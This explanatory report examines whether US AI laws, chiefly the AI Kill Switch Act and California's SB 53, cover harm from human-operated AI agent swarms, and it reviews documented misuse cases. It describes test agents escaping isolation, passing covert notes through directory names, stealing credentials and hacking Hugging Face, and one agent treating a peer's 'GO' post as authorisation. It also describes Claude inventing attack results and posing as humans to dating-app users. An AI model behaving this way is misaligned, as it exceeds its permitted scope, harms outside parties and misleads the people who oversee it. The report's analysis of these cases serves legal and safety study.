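# Human-operated agent swarms and the rules written for autonomous AI

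## What is a human-operated agent swarm, and why might rules miss it?

A human-operated agent swarm is a group of AI agents, sometimes dozens, sometimes thousands, that work in parallel on the goals of one person or group. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. It might search the web, run code, send messages or log in to other computers, and it continues until it finishes the task or somebody stops it.

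Many existing and proposed rules for advanced AI apply only to companies that train very large models, or only where no human is meaningfully in charge. A person who rents access to a model and directs 500 copies of it may fall outside both kinds of rule, because they didn't train the model and are fairly clearly in charge. However, courts have dealt for centuries with people who use tools to do harm, and it isn't obvious that an AI tool changes much.

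### How one agent becomes many

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The first is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The second is a "harness", software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back in. The third is a "scaffold", which connects the model to particular tools and to extras such as memory. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model plans again. A chatbot that answers a question once doesn't run this loop. The harness can also include checkpoints where the agent waits for human approval. Removing them speeds up the work but gives the operator less control over it.

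One specification can run as many separate agents, each with its own task and working memory. Usually a lead agent takes the operator's goal, splits it into tasks, assigns them to worker agents and combines the results. Commercial coding agents already work this way. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (July 2026) describes a model that did the same to produce its proof. The prompt told the model to delegate to as many as 64 agents.

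Agents that can affect one another also behave differently from the same number of agents working separately. One agent's error can spread to the rest, and copies built to the same design can all have the same flaw. Large swarms exist, but Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that, outside coding, few of the organisations they consulted were deliberately connecting agents into larger systems.

### What the operator still does

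The operator is the person or group that sets a swarm's goals and can stop it. Operators normally also supply the accounts and money and review some of the output. How much they do beyond that varies widely.

One well-documented example of a large swarm comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used a swarm in September to settle a famous question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. The group that found the answer had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates that the computing cost several million dollars.

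The staff actively managed the agents. They chose the problems and gave different groups of agents different versions of the question. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that result to build on. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

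The operators cannot have read everything. The agents sent 2.7 million messages during the 88 hours they worked on Navier–Stokes, an average of more than eight a second. A person reading one message every second, without sleeping, would need a month. Even to steer the agents, the operators relied on an AI's summary of what the agents had found. This mattered little here, because software could check the finished proof line by line. When a swarm sends emails or probes computer networks, its work is harder to check, and the emails have already gone out by the time anyone looks.

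In agency law, the body of law about people who act for others, a principal is the person on whose behalf and under whose control someone else acts. Here, a nominal principal means a person who is formally in charge of agents but in practice decides or reviews little of what they do. OpenAI's mathematicians weren't nominal principals, because they kept making decisions that changed the course of the work. Somebody who tells 500 agents to "make money with these accounts" and checks on them a week later comes close to being one.

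Reid and colleagues argue that every agent should have an identifiable party who answers for what it does. They also warn that agents can act too fast for any oversight that relies on people stepping in. Both points seem right, but they are hard to reconcile. It is easy to name a person responsible for each agent, but that person may have very little idea what the agents are doing.

### The Hugging Face incident

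Agent swarms came to legislators' attention through an event in which no operator directed the harmful part. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit software to retrieve a hidden string of text. The company had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. It intended each agent to work in isolation, without internet access.

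OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened instead. Agents stuck on their tasks found that they could leave notes for one another in the directory names of a shared software server. They also found a way to reach the internet through that server. Some then searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for the answers to the test. On July 10 an agent collected 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and a day later agents were running commands on the company's servers through previously unknown flaws.

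OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated independently alongside the evaluator METR, counted about 1,200 of them on the message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face. The agents formed a hierarchy without any human designing it or appointing a leader. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the board passed its accumulated work to a successor with more computing budget, which acted as the lead agent and assigned jobs to the others.

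An agent about to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote in its reasoning that the task did not cover real outside companies, and it paused. Another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent then described the post as authorisation in its reasoning and went ahead, although no person had authorised anything. The whole effort did not improve the agents' test scores.

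Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company disclosed its own role on July 21. It described the incident as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

Nobody ordered the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI picked the test, switched off safeguards and ran the machines, so there was still a responsible organisation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the suit accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. Smalley (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta also calls the attack foreseeable, because OpenAI tested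 models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The case is weeks old, and Bonta's claims are so far only allegations.

OpenAI's account also warns that others may use the same abilities deliberately, as some attackers had already begun to do. Legislators, however, focused mostly on machines acting by themselves.

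### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The incident gave the sponsors their leading example, but it did not prompt them to write the bill. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed anything.

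The bill would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop their AI systems and to cut off users. They would have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and after such an incident the department could order a slowdown or a shutdown. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The duties would apply only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

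A person with a swarm of rented agents would therefore have no duties under the bill. It is harder to say whether that person's crimes would count as a covered incident and trigger the company's duties. Two of the definition's four branches apply no matter who gave the orders. They cover interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and concealment by the AI system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The other two depend on intention. One covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. The other covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its "developer or operator" did not intend.

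Suppose a thief orders 500 agents to steal a customer database. If the thief counts as the operator, the agents are pursuing the goal their operator intended, and nobody has lost control. But the bill never defines "operator", and one provision lists operators and users separately. If the thief is only a user, then neither the developer nor the company running the system intended the theft, and the bill's wording could cover it. The bill's examples of lost control, such as a system altering its safety restrictions without permission, suggest that the drafters intended the narrower meaning, which would exclude the theft.

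The bill does deal with human wrongdoers in one place. A covered company must be able to suspend any account that the company or the department identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law. That could stop a swarm quickly if the swarm runs on the company's own service.

The Hugging Face break-in might itself fall outside the bill. Covered incidents exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the breach began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents got out. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu was pressing for a vote before the session ended.

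Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, describes two other bills with the same theme. The Senate blocked one, the AI Emergency Button Act, in September. Josh Gottheimer, a co-sponsor of the other, the Stop Rogue AI Act, warned of AI systems hacking organisations "with no person at the wheel". His bill might be more useful against human-operated swarms, since it calls for national standards for tracking agents and verifying who operates them.

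### Four things that can trigger a rule

Laws that might apply to a swarm start from different facts. Four kinds of fact matter most:

- Who trained the model, and how large it is. The Kill Switch Act's cost and revenue thresholds are of this kind.
- Whether a human is in charge. An autonomy condition is wording that makes a rule apply only where no human meaningfully directs, supervises or decides.
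- How many people are involved. Criminal conspiracy, for instance, generally requires an agreement between at least two people.
- What someone intended or should have foreseen. Most ordinary criminal law and much of the law on compensation for harm work this way.

The table applies them to one theft of a customer database, committed in three ways. It assumes the agents run on a model from a company large enough to meet the Kill Switch Act's thresholds.

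| Who commits the theft | Large model and developer? | No human in charge? | Several people? | Intent or foresight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents acting alone | Yes | Yes | No | No intent; foresight is arguable |
| One person with 500 agents | Yes for the developer, no for the person | No, unless the person is only nominally in charge | No | Yes, if the person ordered the theft |
| 50 human hackers | No | No | Yes | Yes |

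The thief with 500 agents personally meets only the last trigger. The developer still has duties, but they help much less if the thief has downloaded an open-weight model, which anybody can run without the developer's supervision. The thief also has no accomplices in the legal sense, whereas fifty human hackers would have to find and trust one another, and any of them could go to the police.

The middle row also depends heavily on what the operator typed. If the order is "find out everything you can about this competitor" instead of "steal the database", and the agents break in without further instruction, the operator looks more like a nominal principal, so a rule with an autonomy condition might apply. But intent to steal becomes much harder to prove, and a prosecutor or a victim may have to argue that the operator should have foreseen the break-in.

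On one view, the rules miss human-operated swarms. The special duties in AI laws (reporting incidents, keeping a shutdown ready) take effect before or during harm, but they fall on developers or apply to runaway systems. The operator faces only general law, which mostly takes effect afterwards, even though the swarm may give one person the reach of a large criminal group.

The opposing view is that this is the easiest of the three cases. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, argues that the law would be clear if a person had carried out these break-ins, but that nobody can yet say who is liable for an agent that acted by itself. When an operator orders a theft, the court has a human defendant with a motive, and probably a payment record too. On this view, the 500 agents are equipment, like 500 rented servers, and the operator is guilty of theft whether or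 not an AI statute covers the case.

Both views could be correct, since they are partly about different things. The first concerns duties that apply in advance, and the second concerns blame afterwards. They conflict when the operator gave a vague order and never checked what the agents did, and when the operator can't be identified or has no money to pay.

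## What have people done with agent swarms so far?

Apart from OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, most of the well-documented swarms belonged to hackers. Much of the public information about them comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and publishes reports on some of the users it bans. Anthropic gives each group a code starting with GTG, short for "Generative Threat Group".

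### GTG-1002: a state group and about 30 targets

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

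A human operator entered a target, and Claude split the attack into small jobs and handed them to other copies of itself. Each job looked like routine technical work on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The agents looked for weaknesses, broke in, sorted the stolen data by intelligence value and wrote up their progress. At their busiest, they carried out several operations a second.

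Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. It doesn't say what counts as a unit of work, so the figure is best read as rough.

Anthropic also doesn't say how many decisions the humans made, but it does say what they decided besides the choice of target: whether to go from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to get further into a network, and which data to take and keep. It gives timings for two examples. In one, agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the break-in. In the other, agents spent two to six hours on a database and the human spent five to twenty minutes. Even with the longest human times and the shortest agent times, the human accounted for only about a seventh of the total working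 time in each case.

The agents waited for these operators' approval at the most important steps, so the operators were more than nominal principals. But like OpenAI's mathematicians, they relied on summaries written by AI, and theirs were unreliable. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as credentials that didn't work. The operators had to check its claims carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

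GTG-1002 was well funded and professionally run, so it is weak evidence of what one person can do. The cases from 2026 are more useful for that.

### GTG-50029: one activist using other people's keys

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A single French-speaking activist carried out one of them, GTG-50029, in spring 2026, attacking European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them.

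The activist built the tools with Claude's help and used a framework that managed several sub-agents. The sub-agents scouted the targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 organisations. The agents took about 140,000 records from a company that runs software for political campaigns, and some of these records listed people's political opinions. The data taken totalled between 12 and 26 gigabytes and included party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some of them from minors.

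The activist then combined this material with tens of millions of rows from other data breaches, including national health identifiers, and built a search engine on the dark web. Visitors could search by name for people connected to the targeted political movement. Banning the activist from Claude does not undo the release of that data.

The activist also paid for none of the AI, instead using API keys collected from published software where companies had left them exposed. An API key is a secret string of characters that a customer's software sends to an AI provider to identify the account to bill. The activist rotated between the keys, which mixed the swarm's requests in with those of the real owners. The campaign ran this way for a month.

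Criminals can resell stolen keys or use them to run agents at the owner's expense. Anthropic points out that stolen keys also hide the operator, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. This weakens the argument that a human operator is an easy defendant, since the payment record leads to a victim instead. The provider can disable a key once it notices the abuse, but the operator can switch to another. Identity checks on new customers wouldn't catch the operator, who is using an existing customer's account.

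Other groups use the same cover. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation, stole keys from a company in the AI industry and switched to using them for its attacks. It later attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic says that all the keys came from its customers' systems and that nobody broke into its own systems in these cases.

### GTG-10007 and GTG-50014: small groups with many victims

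GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers, probably living in the city of Changsha. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes part of the operation as the work of two undergraduates. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates but doesn't give the size of the group. One of the undergraduates was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company.

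The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company, and names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also got into a retailer's live systems. The group used a lead agent with many sub-agents for scouting and for the work that followed a break-in. The agents saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so the operators could stop and later resume without explaining everything again.

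Some of the work ran with nobody present. Thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule, including US military and government web pages. Other software summarised this material and scored it as intelligence. Separate agents searched for unknown flaws in network equipment, and one of these workflows turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The humans mainly improved the system and read its output. They took over manually during some break-ins. Anthropic saw them do this only against victims inside China, although the automated scouting covered governments in several regions.

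GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for several hackers whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. Individual members ran large parts of the operation. One member broke into a software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The stolen data included more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, digital passes that keep a user signed in, from more than 40 companies' Microsoft cloud accounts. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

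Members of the group also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. At an airline, they gained access to systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

These operators often gave the agents a general goal, such as getting whatever a stolen login could reach, and let them work out the rest. Anthropic adds that the operator often may not have understood the network the agents were stealing from. This matters for the legal questions because such a person clearly wants a crime to happen but may not know which crime it is or who the victim is.

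### A hundred characters of instructions

The best evidence from outside Anthropic is a Reuters investigation, published in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen copies of an agent platform called Cairn that hackers had accidentally left open to view, so he could watch them work. From late September, the busiest hacker, a Chinese speaker, used agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.

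This hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimates that the AI cost about $5,000 in total, or $50 for each success. The agents appeared to run on a mix of Claude Code and models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

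Reuters identified the victims from the hacker's own records, and several confirmed an incident. But Deere, which makes farm equipment, saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took, so "100 companies breached" may overstate the harm.

The attack on the Mexican government a few months earlier needed far more human direction and did far more damage. Gambit Security, an Israeli firm that analysed the attacker's logs, says one person exposed about 195 million identities and took roughly 150 gigabytes of tax, civil and voter records. The attacker sent more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code and passed information to an OpenAI model for analysis. Gambit counts ten government bodies and a financial institution among the victims, while Hackread's *Hacker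 Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* counts nine agencies. Gambit repeated its account in a press release about raising $61 million, so it had a reason to make the story sound dramatic.

Speed may matter as much as the number of victims. In a case Google investigated, a financially motivated attacker used several agents to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* adds that the agents fixed technical problems without an operator. They also ran from inside an organisation the attacker had already hacked, so their traffic appeared to come from that organisation, which can hide an operator much as using a stolen key can.

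Swarms also fail, sometimes in ways a person wouldn't. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai who gave a DeepSeek-based agent a task in May 2026 and apparently left it to choose its targets. The agent didn't fully compromise any of them, while the hacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations. The agent then exposed the whole operation by accidentally making the hacker's files public on the internet.

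In July, the security company Hunt.io found a similar campaign in which one agent wrongly reported a success. According to *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, other agents kept receiving work based on that report even after more than 27 follow-up tests had failed. The campaign still broke into several systems.

### Fraud, propaganda and surveillance

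The largest fraud in Anthropic's 2026 collection came from a Chinese app studio, GTG-15001, which ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April, Claude played more than 4,700 invented characters and talked with at least 25,000 people, who believed they were meeting humans. It sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly two every second. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio told the characters never to admit they were AI, and hired real people for the video calls that Claude couldn't make. Claude stayed in character when some users told it about serious illness or distress.

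A studio with employees isn't a lone operator. Several of the propaganda and surveillance cases do involve one person:

| Case | Who ran it | What the AI did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-54006 | One person in Bangladesh, with 29 Claude accounts | Wrote at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories that favoured a party out of power | Matching videos appeared on several channels; Anthropic found no wider audience |
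| GTG-54004 | One person in Kenya | Wrote political posts in batches of 50, styled as ordinary citizens' opinions | The posts reached no real audience that Anthropic could find |
| GTG-84002 | One person whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Supported a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts and drafted testimony for a UN human rights session | Activity on several platforms; Anthropic could not confirm any effect on policy |
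| GTG-50027 | One consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service | Did most of the engineering for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards | The ban did not stop the finished system, which runs on local AI models |

Not all of these are agent swarms. The Bangladeshi operation was mostly a program that repeatedly asked Claude for a fixed batch of stories, and the consultant in Mali used Claude in place of a team of engineers. Still, these cases show that one person can now produce what used to take a staffed office. The propaganda cases also suggest that producing a lot of material is much easier than getting anybody to read it, though a hacker's agents don't need an audience to do damage.

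### Does skill still matter?

*A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a beginner who breached 14 companies and left obvious gaps in the work. This could be an isolated case, but a larger study had similar findings. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

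Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The number of different hacking techniques an account used was a similarly weak guide, at 0.27. The higher-scoring accounts used Claude for live work inside networks they had already entered. For example, the 54 accounts that used it to help them move from one computer to another averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

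From this, Guru and colleagues argue that orchestration now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. By orchestration they mean how well a user connects agents and tools so that an attack moves from stage to stage by itself. Their main example is GTG-1002, which scored the full 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

The statistics don't directly test this argument, though it is plausible. The standard catalogue of hacking techniques has no entry for orchestration, so the researchers couldn't count it across the 832 accounts. Their numbers show that skill matters less than investigators used to assume, but the claim about what has replaced skill relies heavily on one famous case.

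The same data suggest that swarms were unusual among these hackers. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malicious software, and only 6.5% used it to move through a victim's network. The study ended in March 2026, before most of the Cairn, GTG-50029 and Google activity, so these proportions may have changed since.

### How far to trust these accounts

Anthropic sees what people do with Claude but much less of what happens afterwards. It chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical. The cases are good evidence that one person can attack dozens of organisations, but not of how often this happens. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in appearing capable and vigilant.

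Outside investigators have a different bias. Fagerland, Unit 42 and Hunt.io all found operators who had left their files or software open to the internet. Hackers who avoid that mistake are probably more skilled, and they don't appear in this kind of research.

The largest gap concerns open-weight models, because no provider sees how people use them. The Hacker News reports that Google suspects a group with links to China of breaking into cloud accounts and running an open-weight model there, where AI companies could not see the activity. There is little public evidence of large swarms running on open-weight models, but there would be little even if such swarms were common.

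Some of these cases may not show what individuals can do. GTG-1002 had a government behind it, and GTG-10007 collected material that matched Chinese state priorities. The evidence that one person can do all this alone comes mainly from GTG-50029, the hacker on Cairn and the attack in Mexico. Even in those cases, investigators inferred from accounts and logs that one person was responsible, and none of the reports names a culprit.

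### What the humans kept for themselves

In nearly all of the hacking cases, people chose the targets and reviewed the results, while agents did most of the work in between. Anthropic makes the same observation about its 2026 cases and adds that humans decided how to make money from the results. It also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since humans directed every step of several of the worst break-ins.

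The operators differed, however, in how much of the target selection they did themselves. GTG-1002's operators named a particular organisation and approved the break-in. The hacker on Cairn aimed at online shops in four countries, but it isn't clear who drew up the list of 1,200 sites. The hacker in Zhuhai seems to have left even the choice of victims to the agent.

Human review also came at different stages. GTG-1002's operators looked at the agents' findings before a break-in and could have stopped it. People read reports on material that GTG-10007's scheduled agents had already collected, so their review came too late to protect the victims. Both kinds of operator are in charge in the everyday sense, but whether both meet a legal test of meaningful human direction depends on each law's wording.

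## Do US frontier AI laws cover harm that a person directs?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models. All three laws impose duties on the companies that train these models and require nothing of a person who runs an agent swarm. The companies must generally plan for and report a disaster that a customer deliberately causes with their model if it involves a biological weapon. Whether they must do so for a cyberattack or a mass theft depends on how closely the customer was watching the agents.

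California's law, SB 53, came first, and the other two copy its main definitions.

### Who has duties under SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

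An operator who rents agents has trained nothing and so is not a frontier developer, regardless of the swarm's size. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, counts towards the computing total, but the developer must be the person who used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A criminal who retrains a downloaded model with little computing power to remove its safeguards probably doesn't qualify.

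Large frontier developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

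Under SB 53, California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no fine for smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report incidents. Members of the public, including a swarm's victims, can report incidents but don't have to.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses of over $1 billion. Making the model available to others can count as the developer's contribution, so the definition doesn't automatically exclude a customer's crime.

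The harm must also come from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

- **Weapons:** it gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Crime:** it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
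- **Evasion:** it evades the control of its developer or its user.

Only the crime route has an autonomy condition. A nerve agent attack that kills 60 people fits the definition even if a terrorist read every message while 400 AI agents helped to make the weapon. But if a hacker supervises 400 AI agents just as closely while they shut down hospital computers, and 60 patients die, the hacker's supervision keeps the attack outside the crime route.

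The hacker's case might still be covered as evasion of control. If the agents follow standing orders to switch to a stolen key after the developer bans the hacker's account, the model has arguably evaded its developer's control while obeying its user. The wording requires it to evade only one of them. This reading is strained, though, because the hacker is the one evading control.

SB 53's exclusions include information that is already public, lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in the value of a company's shares. None of its exclusions is specifically for harm that a person directs, so only the autonomy condition excludes such harm.

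The definition of a critical safety incident doesn't fill the gap. It has four categories:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or theft of or tampering with them, that causes death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

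When people lose money but nobody is hurt, only the categories for harm and deception can apply. Both refer to the definition of catastrophic risk, so the autonomy condition usually applies to them too.

The condition also affects whistleblowers. SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". An employee who warns that the company is ignoring criminal swarms that people closely supervise may not qualify on that ground, although California's general whistleblower law still applies.

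### One operator and 200,000 thefts

Suppose one operator uses 400 agents, all running on a large frontier developer's model, to steal $6,000 from each of 200,000 people. Each agent commits 500 thefts and takes $3 million. Together they take $1.2 billion, which passes the $1 billion threshold.

SB 53 imposes no duties on the operator, who does not have to register the swarm, keep records, report what happened or be able to stop the agents.

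The developer's duties begin before the thefts, because its framework must cover how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The autonomy condition matters less at this stage, since a model that can steal from 200,000 people while its operator watches can probably do so unsupervised. A competent assessment of unsupervised theft should therefore find the dangerous ability even if an operator later directs the thefts.

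Safeguards are different because a developer could focus on stopping agents from committing crimes unprompted and do much less about customers who order crimes. It could, for example, skip identity checks and still argue that it had dealt with the risk SB 53 describes.

After the thefts, the developer has to report them only if they fit the definition, and that depends on what the operator was doing:

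| What the operator does | Is there meaningful human oversight? | Does the crime route apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the targets, reads the results and approves each batch | Yes | No |
| Clicks "approve" after every 1,000 thefts without reading anything | Doubtful | Arguably |
| Gives one order and comes back a week later | Probably not | Probably, if the thefts are a single incident |

SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful", which makes the middle row hard to classify. The operator there clicks 200 times, and each click approves $6 million of theft. At 30 seconds a click, the whole operation gets 100 minutes of human attention. Defenders of the wording can fairly reply that "meaningful" is meant to exclude this kind of token supervision, and a court could well agree.

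But suppose the operator rejects five of the 200 batches because those victims' banks have good fraud detection. This is a real intervention, because it changes what the agents do. The condition requires that there be no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision, so any one of the three seems to be enough to defeat it if it is meaningful. It isn't clear whether a court should judge the operation as a whole or each theft separately. If it judges each theft separately, the 195,000 thefts in the other batches might still count as unsupervised.

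The bottom row matters most for the claim that these laws ignore harm directed by people. A person who gives an order and leaves has still directed the crime. But "oversight", "intervention" and "supervision" describe what a person does during the work, and none naturally means giving the original instruction. On this reading, SB 53 does cover some harm that a person orders, provided the person then leaves the agents alone.

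Summaries of the law can hide this. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* shortens the condition to "autonomous", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) uses "unsupervised" for the same wording in the Illinois law, which is closer to the statute. A swarm that carries out an absent criminal's orders is clearly unsupervised, but whether it is autonomous is debatable.

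Oddly, a criminal who checks the agents' work does not trigger the developer's duty to report, though a careless one may. The state-backed hackers of GTG-1002 read their agents' findings for several minutes before approving a break-in, so their attacks would probably have fallen outside the crime route even if they had caused billions of dollars in damage.

The developer may also be unable to tell which row applies. Its logs can show that somebody clicked "approve", but not whether that person had read anything. A company that would prefer not to report could cite the clicks as evidence that a person directed the agents.

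### Are the thefts a single incident?

Even if nobody supervised the agents, the $1.2 billion loss would be reportable under SB 53 only if it arose from "a single incident", a term the law doesn't define either. If every theft is its own incident, the largest is worth $6,000 and the developer has nothing to report.

Whether the harm counts as a single incident would depend on the facts. Most people would say it does if the agents emptied 200,000 accounts in one weekend through one flaw at one bank, but probably not if they spent eight months tricking 200,000 unconnected people.

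An earlier draft avoided the problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on July 16, describes a version of the bill that differed from the enacted law in several ways:

| | Draft in July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "single incident" |
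| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in one, whatever the human's role | Only with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Other crimes | Theft, extortion and serious or violent felonies, "with limited human intervention" | Theft, extortion, murder and assault, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |

The July draft would probably have covered the 200,000 thefts, because they are plainly a scheme or a course of conduct with limited human intervention (200 clicks). If the agents had hacked into the accounts, the operator's role wouldn't have mattered, because that draft had no autonomy condition for cyberattacks.

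This history makes it harder to read "single incident" broadly. When a legislature removes "scheme, or course of conduct" from a bill, a developer's lawyer can argue that it meant to exclude them. The state could answer that SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally, in line with its purposes. One of its opening findings also lists "malicious uses" and AI-enabled hacking among the legislature's concerns. The developer's argument is probably stronger, since the deletion concerns the exact words in dispute.

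### Why does the law have an autonomy condition?

The public explanations give little detail. LegiScan lists amendments on July 17, September 2 and September 5, all after the July hearing. CalMatters' record of a second hearing on September 11, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), quotes the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, describing the bill as "substantially amended" since July. The Assembly passed the bill on September 12 and the Senate agreed to the changes on September 13, so legislators had about a week with the final wording.

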